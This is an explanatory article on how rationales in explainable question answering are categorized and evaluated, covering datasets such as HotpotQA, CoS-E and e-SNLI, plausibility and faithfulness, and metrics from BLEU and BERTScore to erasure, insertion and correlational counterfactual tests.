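# Explainable question answering: whether generated rationales help people or models, and how explanation quality is measured

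## Rationales in question answering and what is asked of them

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary words. The answer may be a phrase copied from a document, a choice from a list, a yes or no, or a few newly written sentences. In explainable question answering, the system also gives a rationale, which is text offered as the reason for the answer. For example, a search tool may highlight the passage its answer came from, and a chatbot may write a justification below its answer or pages of reasoning above it.

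People want rationales because an answer alone gives them little basis for judging it. In fact-checking, for example, users want to know how a model reached its verdict so that they can decide whether and how to rely on it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). It is hard to say when a rationale helps with that decision, partly because "a good rationale" can mean several things. A rationale can convince readers even if it misdescribes the model, and an accurate one may not help anybody.

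### Forms of rationale

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human-written explanations and sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations.

A highlight, or extractive rationale, consists of words or sentences selected from the input. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. The question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the group's album "Apple" came out. The system has two short Wikipedia paragraphs, eight sentences in all. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the rationale is five of the eight sentences, which together identify the singer, Andrew Wood, and connect him to both bands. The other three concern a record label, the years the band was active and the album's eventual release. Researchers usually want a highlight to be short and to be sufficient, meaning that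 it supports the answer without the rest of the text. Some also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that the remaining text no longer supports the answer.

Highlights cannot add information that the input lacks, and many questions depend on knowledge that people rarely write down. For example, the correct answer to the multiple-choice question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" is "have fun". Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" for it in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. In this free-text rationale, the writer supplies common knowledge that is not in the question.

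Structured rationales are also in ordinary language, but the writer has to follow some fixed form. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, use small proofs. Asked whether cheese will melt in the fridge, their model answers in steps:

1. Things put in a cold place stay cold, and a refrigerator cools things; so something put in a refrigerator will stay cold.
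2. The cheese is in the fridge; so the cheese will stay cold.
3. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures; so the cheese will not melt.

Each conclusion should follow from the lines that feed into it, and a reader who doubts the answer can look for the first step that fails. Dalvi and colleagues wanted this because a sentence or two of evidence does not show how the answer follows from it. However, a chain of valid steps can start from a false premise, and in the cheese example the model generated the premises as well as the conclusions. Dalvi and colleagues also set aside which parts of a proof to show a user, so that they could judge whether a derivation is correct separately from whether it is useful to someone.

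Terminology in this field is somewhat inconsistent. Dalvi and colleagues use "rationale" only for a fragment of evidence, some researchers avoid calling highlights "rationales" because the word suggests human-like intent, and many others use "rationale" and "explanation" interchangeably.

### Before the answer or after it

Rationales also differ in when the model writes them. A post-hoc rationale comes after the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning comes before the answer, and the model can use it to reach that answer.

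Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built two systems for labeling the relation between two sentences, which differ in whether the label or the explanation comes first. In the predict-and-explain system, a classifier chooses the label, and a text generator then receives that label as the first word of its explanation. In the explain-then-predict system, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and another chooses the label from the explanation alone. Rajani and colleagues call explaining first "reasoning" and explaining afterwards "rationalization".

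The order in which a system produces its rationale and answer only partly shows whether the rationale reflects how it reached the answer. A post-hoc rationale cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still accurately describe what did. Chain-of-thought can influence the answer, but in general nothing forces the model to use it, because the model still has access to the original question and could in principle reach the same answer whatever it wrote in between. The explain-then-predict system is an exception because its second network receives only the explanation and must predict the label from it.

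### The datasets

Most experiments on rationales use the same few datasets. One of them, HotpotQA, has about 113,000 questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. The people who wrote the questions also marked the supporting sentences.

The hamburger question comes from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), in which crowd workers wrote short reasons for the answers to an existing set of commonsense questions. ECQA is a later and more careful collection for the same questions, and its rationales also explain why the other options are wrong. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area (answer: people). The CoS-E rationale only joins the question and the answer. The ECQA rationale adds that people wait together there, and that nobody waits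 along with a motel or a chair. Some CoS-E rationales contain even less information; one reads, in full, "This word is most relevant".

e-SNLI is the dataset that Camburu and colleagues made for their systems. It is not strictly question answering. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If an adult "holds a stick" in one sentence and walks away "empty-handed" in the other, the label is contradiction, and the human explanation is that holding a stick involves using one's hands. The annotators for e-SNLI, like those for CoS-E, knew the correct label before they wrote anything. Their explanations are therefore post-hoc too: they justify an answer, and they do not record how anyone found it.

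*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording doesn't indicate the steps needed to answer them. To answer the title question, you have to think of comparing Aristotle's dates with the invention of the laptop. Each question is broken into simpler ones, with Wikipedia paragraphs that answer them. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 four-choice science questions built on a "book" of 1,326 elementary facts. In one question, the solver must choose which of four objects would let the most heat through. The book states that metal conducts heat, but the solver has to know that a steel spoon is metal.

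SQuAD 2.0 has no rationales. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created it by adding 53,775 questions to an existing reading-comprehension dataset. The accompanying paragraphs do not answer these questions, but each contains a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling that the paragraph mentions but does not name. The "Bald Eagle Protection Act" appears nearby as a wrong answer, and the correct response is to abstain.

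### What "good" can mean

Plausibility is how convincing people find a rationale. Researchers measure it by asking people or by comparing the rationale with one that a person wrote. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a rationale can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator attached to a model and trained on human explanations of the correct answers. The generator learns to produce what a person would have written, but its training does not require the output to reflect how the model works.

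Neither plausibility nor faithfulness requires the answer to be right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing in support of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. An explanation that accurately describes how the model reached its answer is likewise faithful even if the model's inference was bad.

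The remaining properties concern what somebody can do with the rationale, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the rationale, $y$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the answer the model gives. Simulatability is how much the rationale improves an observer's prediction of the model's answer. If $g$ is the observer's guess, then

$$\text{simulatability} = P(g(x,r)=\hat{y}) - P(g(x)=\hat{y}).$$

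The observer is called the simulator, and may be a person or another model. Human utility is the gain in a person's own accuracy from reading the rationale. With $h$ for the person's answer,

$$\text{human utility} = P(h(x,r)=y) - P(h(x)=y).$$

The two formulas differ only in their target, which is either the model's answer $\hat{y}$ or the correct answer $y$. This difference matters whenever the model is wrong, because a persuasive rationale then helps a reader predict the model's answer but makes the reader less likely to answer correctly. Predictive utility applies to a model rather than a person, and is the change in the model's accuracy on the task when rationales are added to its prompt or training data.

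### Al Capone and the Harlem Renaissance

A rationale can have some of these properties without the others. For example, one StrategyQA question is whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, the Black literary and artistic movement in New York in the 1920s and 1930s. The correct answer is yes. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) quote a rationale that a language model generated for this question: "The Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600's. Al Capone was born in 1888."

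The first date is off by more than two centuries, and the second is also wrong, since Capone was born in 1899. Yet Joshi and colleagues list this rationale as useful, meaning that the readers' majority answer was wrong before they saw it and right afterwards. The false dates may have helped because they imply that the writing existed long before Capone was born, so he could have read it. The true dates support the same correct conclusion, since they make Capone a young man at the movement's height.

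So the rationale has human utility for this question, but it leaves its readers with a false belief about the Harlem Renaissance. Its plausibility depends on the audience, since readers who know the period will reject it and others may find it convincing. A measure based on overlap with a human-written rationale could also score it too highly, because a correct version might differ only in the digits.

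The text alone cannot show whether the rationale is faithful. If the model really did compare those two wrong dates, the rationale describes its reasoning accurately despite the historical errors. If the model answered from some habit picked up in training and then found dates to match, the rationale is unfaithful, and correcting the dates would not change that. Simulatability depends on the model's own answer, which Joshi and colleagues do not print beside the example. A reader of the rationale would guess that the model said yes. If it did, the rationale helps the reader predict the model's answer. If it said no, the rationale misleads the reader about the model, even though it points to the correct answer to the question. Another model given the rationale in its prompt might well become more likely to answer yes, but a model trained on it could learn the wrong century.

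The same list includes the reverse case. A model was asked whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests (the expected answer is yes), and it stated that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur the god of light and peace. The mythology is mostly accurate, but readers still answered incorrectly.

### Who needs which property

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* lists purposes that explanations serve between people: learning from the explainer, checking the explainer's understanding, correcting it, assigning blame to some part of it, and justifying or persuading. Plausibility mostly serves persuasion, and the paper treats it as an incentive of the explainer, which makes pursuing it in AI systems an ethical issue. That seems right for rationales attached to wrong answers, but it is a little harsh otherwise, since a reader who finds a sound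 rationale unconvincing will get nothing from it.

A user who wants to learn the answer needs human utility, while a user checking the system's answer needs something narrower, error verifiability, which means that the rationale lets the reader tell whether the answer it supports is correct. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that persuasive explanations of wrong answers may make errors harder to notice and encourage over-reliance, which is accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. They prefer to judge rationales by whether people can act on them well, and they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. But they also suggest treating a model's rationale as an argument for a person to evaluate, rather than valuing it for revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These two positions are in tension, because an argument with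 true premises and valid steps is good evidence for its conclusion however the model reached it. Faithfulness becomes indispensable when the user wants to contest how a decision was made.

Developers also need rationales that reflect what the model actually relied on. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A rationale about theology would have been far more plausible than one based on the headers, but it would have hidden the fault.

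An overseer, such as an auditor or regulator, has to judge how a system will behave in use, and so needs rationales that help predict its answers to new questions (simulatability). Knowing that the model compares dates is more useful to an overseer than knowing its answer about Al Capone.

A pipeline that feeds rationales to another model strictly needs only predictive utility from them. Rajani and colleagues built such a pipeline, in which one language model writes an explanation and a separate classifier reads it with the question and answer options before choosing an answer. The explanation has to improve the classifier's performance, but it does not have to convince a person or even make sense to one.

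## Plausibility: whether a rationale convinces people or matches what people wrote

Researchers measure plausibility by similarity to a human rationale or by human ratings, as Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues note in *UNIREX* (2022). Similarity is easy to compute and repeatable. Human ratings measure plausibility more directly, since a rationale can convince readers without resembling anything an annotator wrote.

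Many papers use similarity to human explanations as a substitute for human judgment. Sun, for example, compares generated explanations with human ones on two text-similarity metrics to estimate how plausible users would find the generated ones. How well this works depends a lot on whether the rationale is a highlight or free text.

### Comparing highlights

Suppose that a person marks the words "hamburger with friends" as the reason for answering "have fun" to the hamburger question, and a model marks "eating a hamburger with friends". The person also marked three of the model's five words, so the model's precision is 3/5. The model found all three of the person's words, so its recall is 1. Token F1 combines the two:

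$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 1}{0.6 + 1} = 0.75.$$

Intersection-over-union divides the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked, here 3/5, or 0.6. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that puts seven datasets with human highlights into one format, counts a span as a match if this figure is above 0.5, so the model's span counts. If the model had marked only "eating a hamburger", token F1 would be 1/3 and intersection-over-union 1/5, and the span would not count. That seems fair, because "friends" is most of the reason.

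Some models give every word an importance score but don't choose which words to highlight. For these models, DeYoung and colleagues compute the area under the precision-recall curve across all possible cut-offs. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still lists these measures as the common ones.

People disagree about which words to highlight, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. When members of the *ERASER* team marked 100 CoS-E questions, their highlights had an average token F1 of 0.65 against the existing highlights. On e-SNLI, individual annotators averaged 0.80 against the majority. A model that scores 0.65 on CoS-E is therefore about as close to the reference as another careful person would be.

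Agreement with human highlights also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that typical instructions don't ask for all the evidence, so the output of a model built to select all of it won't match the highlights. For example, if a review uses the word "great" twice, an annotator may reasonably mark it once, and a model that marks both then loses precision.

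### Comparing free text

For free-text rationales, the traditional metric is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that appear in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference.

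Suppose the reference is the CoS-E rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Changing "good" to "bad" makes it a reason against the answer, but the changed sentence still has a very high BLEU of 0.75. It shares 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 4 of 6 four-word sequences with the reference. "People eat together because they enjoy each other's company" is arguably a better reason than the reference, but its BLEU is zero because the two have no words in common.

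BERTScore is meant to fix this by comparing meanings. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and the metric pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. Say the reference is "friends relax" and the candidate is "people unwind together". With made-up similarities of 0.7 for "friends" and "people", 0.9 for "relax" and "unwind", and 0.4 for "together" and its best match, recall is (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 and precision is (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.67. F1 is then 0.73, while BLEU would again be zero. However, BERTScore would probably also score the "bad time" sentence highly, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

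BERTScore tracks human judgment better than BLEU, but its correlation with human judgment is still weak for explanations. The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), reports a correlation of 0.64 between the metric's recall and human ratings of whether shortened texts kept their meaning, against 0.46 for BLEU, but shortening a text leaves fairly little freedom about what to write. *e-ViL* (2021) compares metrics with human scores for 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. BERTScore and METEOR, another similarity metric, did best, but the highest correlation was only 0.293. On one of the datasets, BLEU had no significant correlation with human scores. BERTScore's correlation with human utility is close to zero.

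Word overlap fails as a measure of explanations because one answer can have many good reasons. Good translations resemble each other because the source sentence fixes most of the content, but good explanations can appeal to different facts, stop at different depths or rule out the alternatives. *e-ViL* similarly suggests that the dataset where BLEU failed has more complex and speculative explanations, which leave more ways to explain the same thing. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) finds the same problem in text-only question answering. On ECQA, BLEU and BERTScore matched human judgments of grammar well but clearly diverged from human judgments of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People also approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

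A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a free-text rationale is bad. A high score is somewhat better evidence that the rationale is good, but a single wrong word can make the score misleading.

### How good the human references are

Similarity to a human rationale also indicates quality only if the human rationale is good. Rajani and colleagues collected each CoS-E explanation from a single crowd worker. Their web form rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or only copied the question or an answer option. They also deleted formulaic explanations, such as ones stating that the answer is "the only option that is correct", and had workers write new ones. They acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy.

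Later researchers found out how noisy the CoS-E explanations are. The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, is the explanation for 529 different questions in the larger version of CoS-E, or nearly 5% of the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović think that one worker was probably responsible. Sun and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations in the development set add no background knowledge. For *WT5?!* (2020), researchers wrote their own explanations for some of the questions. These got a very low BLEU score against the CoS-E references, largely because the references were so poor. A model trained on CoS-E could have scored higher than the researchers by imitating its poor explanations.

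ECQA fixes much of this because each of its rationales combines one sentence per answer option, as *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) describes. This gives a metric more substance to compare against, but each question still has only one reference, so a model that gives a different good reason loses points.

Even careful annotators explain the same item differently. The e-SNLI test set has three explanations for each item, and Camburu and colleagues found low BLEU scores between them. In their 2021 review, Wiegreffe and Marasović concluded that researchers should not assume there is a single correct explanation. They recommended collecting several explanations for each item wherever good ones vary, and having a second group of workers edit what the first group wrote.

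Now that models often write well, a similarity metric can also penalize explanations that differ from the reference because they are better. In the *WT5?!* study, human raters scored the largest model's explanations about the same as the human references on most datasets, and 12% higher on e-SNLI.

### Ratings by people and by models

Researchers can instead ask people to judge rationales directly, but there is no standard scale. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* rates qualities such as grammar, sufficiency and conciseness separately on a three-point scale. Other studies ask raters to pass or fail a rationale on each of several criteria, or to choose the better of two. The same rationale can be judged differently depending on the question, so a "plausibility" score is hard to interpret without the wording that raters saw.

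Raters also disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. When Sun and colleagues asked three raters which of two rationales supplied background knowledge, kappa was 0.43.

Some disagreement among raters reflects differences in their expertise or background. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees flawed reasoning. They argue that researchers should collect and report plausibility ratings by rater expertise. They also object to averaging away disagreement on subjective questions, such as whether a post is hate speech, because people with different backgrounds may give different but equally valid explanations.

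Human ratings are slow and expensive, and many researchers now use language models as raters instead. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost per rationale at about $0.60 for three people and $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra. The model judged whether rationales about images were grounded, and people also accepted 238 of the 247 rationales it accepted. It was stricter than they were, and in 33 of the 42 disagreements it rejected a rationale that most people had accepted.

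Model judges seem to agree with people more when a criterion is easier to check. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people and a model judge guessed the answer from a question and a rationale, without seeing the image, and agreed on 83% of 250 items. This is good agreement, but it concerns whether the rationale points to an answer rather than whether it is convincing. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) studied explanations of software failures. Model and human raters largely agreed on the criteria about causes and fixes. They agreed less on whether an explanation was brief enough, and the human raters were never unanimous on that criterion.

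Expert judgment is even harder to match. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several language models with a legal expert on rationales for human rights cases. When given examples of the expert's judgments, most of the models reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 on whether a rationale was sufficient. These figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents.

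### Arguing for and against the same answer

All of these ratings depend on raters being able to assess a rationale without being swayed by it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is doubtful even for everyday questions.

They took 100 questions, half from CommonsenseQA (the source of the CoS-E questions) and half from Social IQA, whose questions are about how people in short everyday scenes will feel or act. For each question they kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The language model GPT-4o then wrote two rationales for each answer, one for why it was plausible and one for why it was implausible. They instructed the model to argue each side "no matter what", and each rationale was at most two sentences long.

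One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. The supporting rationale is that a bedroom is private and quiet. The opposing rationale is that people in many households share their bedrooms. Both draw attention to circumstances that might hold, without adding a fact about the person in the question.

People recruited online rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the supporting rationale, the opposing rationale or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for 3,000 ratings in all. The ratings without any rationale came from an earlier study of the same questions, so the results don't track how individual people's ratings changed. Seventeen language models rated the same items.

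The table gives the average change from the rating without a rationale, for Social IQA first and CommonsenseQA second.

| Rationale shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Correct | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.26 / +0.25 | +0.42 / +0.31 |
| Supporting | Wrong | +0.47 / +0.45 | +0.88 / +1.03 | +0.82 / +0.92 |
| Opposing | Correct | −1.39 / −1.08 | −1.70 / −1.74 | −1.09 / −1.21 |
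| Opposing | Wrong | −0.49 / −0.45 | −0.74 / −0.76 | −0.45 / −0.47 |
| Both | Correct | −0.75 / −0.65 | −0.60 / −0.54 | −0.32 / −0.36 |
| Both | Wrong | +0.05 / −0.17 | +0.16 / +0.25 | +0.22 / +0.30 |

The opposing rationales had the largest effect, lowering people's ratings of correct answers by more than one point on a scale that spans four points. In one scene, Riley covers their arms with a blanket, and the question is what Riley needed to do first. The correct answer is to get a blanket from the closet. The opposing rationale was that the sentence implies Riley already had the blanket, and it lowered the answer's average rating by 3.2 points.

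Supporting rationales made people rate correct answers lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes it seem less plausible. Readers expect a speaker to say no more than necessary, so an argument that "music room" is a plausible place for a piano lesson may suggest that it is only plausible, not obvious. The models' ratings did not drop on average.

Most of the shifts are statistically significant. The exception among the human ratings is the shift from supporting rationales on Social IQA (p = 0.069), perhaps because the test pooled correct and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions. Palta and colleagues also report an "anchoring" effect, in which answers that started with higher ratings rose less or fell further. I'd be more careful with this effect, because noise in the first ratings produces the same pattern. Answers that happened to score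 too high at first will tend to score lower the second time.

Without a rationale, people rated correct answers about 1.8 points above wrong ones on Social IQA and 1.9 points above on CommonsenseQA. When each answer came with a rationale supporting it, both gaps shrank to about 1 point, so the rationales made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A high plausibility rating therefore shows that a rationale is persuasive, but it is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

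Measuring persuasion by how far a rating moves would give a sound rationale for an obvious answer a negative score. Replacing the people with models would also change the result, because supporting rationales raised the models' ratings of wrong answers about twice as much as they raised people's. Having raters judge the answer before they see the rationale is a sensible precaution.

The study was narrow in scope. One model wrote all the rationales, the questions were in English, and the raters were university graduates in the United States. They rated the answers, whereas most plausibility studies ask about the rationale itself. But nearly everyone is an expert in common sense, and people may well be easier to sway on subjects they know less about.

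### Whether plausibility without faithfulness is harmful

Many researchers consider a plausible rationale dangerous unless it is also faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) shows how easily models produce convincing explanations, using the example of a model that predicts a purchase from a review calling a product expensive but useful and of high quality. The model can justify its prediction with a chain of reasoning, a list of important words, or a changed review that would have reversed the prediction. All three sound right, but none necessarily reflects what the model computed. *Mind the Gap* tested highlights and changed inputs like these from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The explanations largely matched human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process, and some of the changed inputs left the prediction the same.

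The argument for harm is that users take a convincing rationale as a sign that the answer is right. If a model can write a convincing rationale for any answer, the rationale doesn't show whether the answer is right, and users who rely on it trust the model too much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answers were correct without being able to check them directly. Reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and post-hoc explanations could all make wrong answers harder to detect.

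This is evidence only against rationales that are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, which is a separate fault from unfaithfulness. A model that reasons badly can mislead readers even if it reports its reasoning accurately. Faithfulness would help only if it exposed the bad reasoning and the reader could recognize it as bad.

In an opinion paper with no experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a rationale can be highly plausible, of doubtful faithfulness and still useful for making decisions. In their medical example, a model gives the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor decides. They also suggest having several models present arguments for different views, so that people consider more possibilities before deciding. They say this usefulness complements faithfulness but does not replace it. To test it, they propose measuring whether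 people with such rationales make more accurate and better-calibrated decisions than people without them.

Some evidence supports their approach. In the false-trust experiment, showing people both the merits and the demerits of an answer reduced false trust the most, and people remained good at detecting wrong answers. Palta and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because showing both rationales still left a smaller gap between correct and wrong answers than showing none. The results may differ because Palta and colleagues' raters could already answer everyday questions well, so a forced argument against a correct answer mostly added doubt. People in the false-trust experiment could not check the answers, so they may have had more to gain from seeing arguments against them.

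## Faithfulness tested by changing the question

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Researchers cannot read that process directly from a large neural network, so they test faithfulness indirectly. One common approach is to change the question and check whether the answer changes as the rationale implies it should.

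Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval should play no part in such tests. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

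They also think that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will always differ from what the model did on some inputs. Showing that a method fails on one such input is easy and not very informative. It is more useful to know how faithful the method is for a given model, task or kind of question.

### Erasing the highlighted words

If a model really relied on the words in a highlight, removing them should make it less confident in its answer, and keeping only those words should leave it about as confident as before. DeYoung and colleagues turn these two expectations into scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it sees the full input $x$. Let $r$ be the highlight and $x \setminus r$ the input without it. Then

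$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Suppose a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.80 on the hamburger question and highlights "hamburger with friends". Without those words, the question reads "While eating a, what are people trying to do?", and the probability drops to 0.35. With only the highlighted words, it is 0.70. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted words.

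For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over highlights of different sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. On CoS-E, they compared attention weights with LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much each word contributes to the next step. LIME repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.223, while attention had 0.080, hardly better than the 0.072 for random scores. But attention agreed better with human highlights, so the more plausible method was less faithful by this test. The comparison favors LIME a little, because LIME chooses words much as the test judges them, by altering the input and measuring how the prediction changes.

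Erasure tests are less reliable when evidence is redundant. If a review uses "great" twice and the highlight covers only one, the model can still rely on the other after the erasure, so comprehensiveness will be low even if the highlighted word mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, and repeated evidence breaks that assumption. Erasure also produces broken sentences like the one about "eating a", and a model may lose confidence because the text is strange rather than because a reason is missing.

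The scores are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a model a procedure that detects the altered inputs used in erasure tests and treats them differently. On a dataset of questions about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. A high erasure score is therefore good evidence only if nobody has optimized the model for it.

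In some systems, one part selects a highlight and another part answers from the highlight alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat these systems as faithful by design, which would make the test unnecessary. The design guarantees that the answer came from the highlighted words, but it doesn't show why the selector chose them. The selector could compute an answer first and then pick words that signal it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of built-in interpretability need checking like any others.

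### Inserting a word

Erasure doesn't work for free-text rationales, which may contain words that are not in the question. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) added words to the question instead. If an added word changes the model's answer, the new rationale should mention that word.

In one of their examples from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the pair neutral, and its explanation is that not all men are tall. When the researchers change the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switches to contradiction. Its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't include the word "blue".

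They ran the test on versions of T5-base, a small language model by current standards, that they had trained to answer and explain. For each item they tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a second model trained to find insertions that would change the answer. On CoS-E, they found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for 49% to 59% of the test questions, depending on the version. On e-SNLI the range was 31% to 37%. They also read 800 cases to check whether the explanations had paraphrased the inserted words, and none had.

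These percentages are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the researchers searched for failures and a longer search would have found more. A rationale that passes the test may still be unfaithful about something other than the inserted word. A failure can also be ambiguous, because the inserted word might lead the model to focus on another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare, and argue that the rationale should still mention the insertion, since adding it changed the answer.

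They also built new questions out of the rationales themselves. For example, a model labeled one pair of sentences neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When they gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it said that the first entailed the second, contradicting its stated reason. This test needs explanations with a predictable form, and they could build questions this way for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

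### Correlating mentions with influence

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole question as its rationale. They conclude that a faithful rationale has to mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. They also object to treating an insertion as influential only when it changes the answer, because one that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may then count, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

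Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) fixes both problems. It measures the influence of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} |P_{\text{before}}(y) - P_{\text{after}}(y)|.$$

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a teacher in a museum. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy a field trip" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 100% to 2.8% and raised that of "contradiction" from 0% to 97.2%. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is (0.972 + 0.972)/2, or about 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. The new explanation mentioned "exultantly".

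Let $E_i$ be 1 if the rationale mentions the word inserted in case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The CCT is the ordinary correlation between mentions and influence:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})(I_i - \bar{I})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}}.$$

The two tests can rank datasets in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, ECQA did better than e-SNLI on the insertion test, with 24% of the answer-changing words left unmentioned compared with 29%. But ECQA did worse on the CCT, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.41 for e-SNLI. The ECQA rationales are long and repeat much of the question, so they include the inserted word whether or not it changed the answer.

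The CCT requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't always reveal. The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues therefore introduces a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which replaces $I$ with a yes-or-no record of whether the answer changed. Suppose researchers insert a word into each of 100 questions and get these counts:

| | Rationale mentions the word | Rationale doesn't mention it | Total |
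|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the phi coefficient, which here is

$$\phi = \frac{12 \times 64 - 8 \times 16}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 28 \times 72}} = \frac{640}{1796} \approx 0.36.$$

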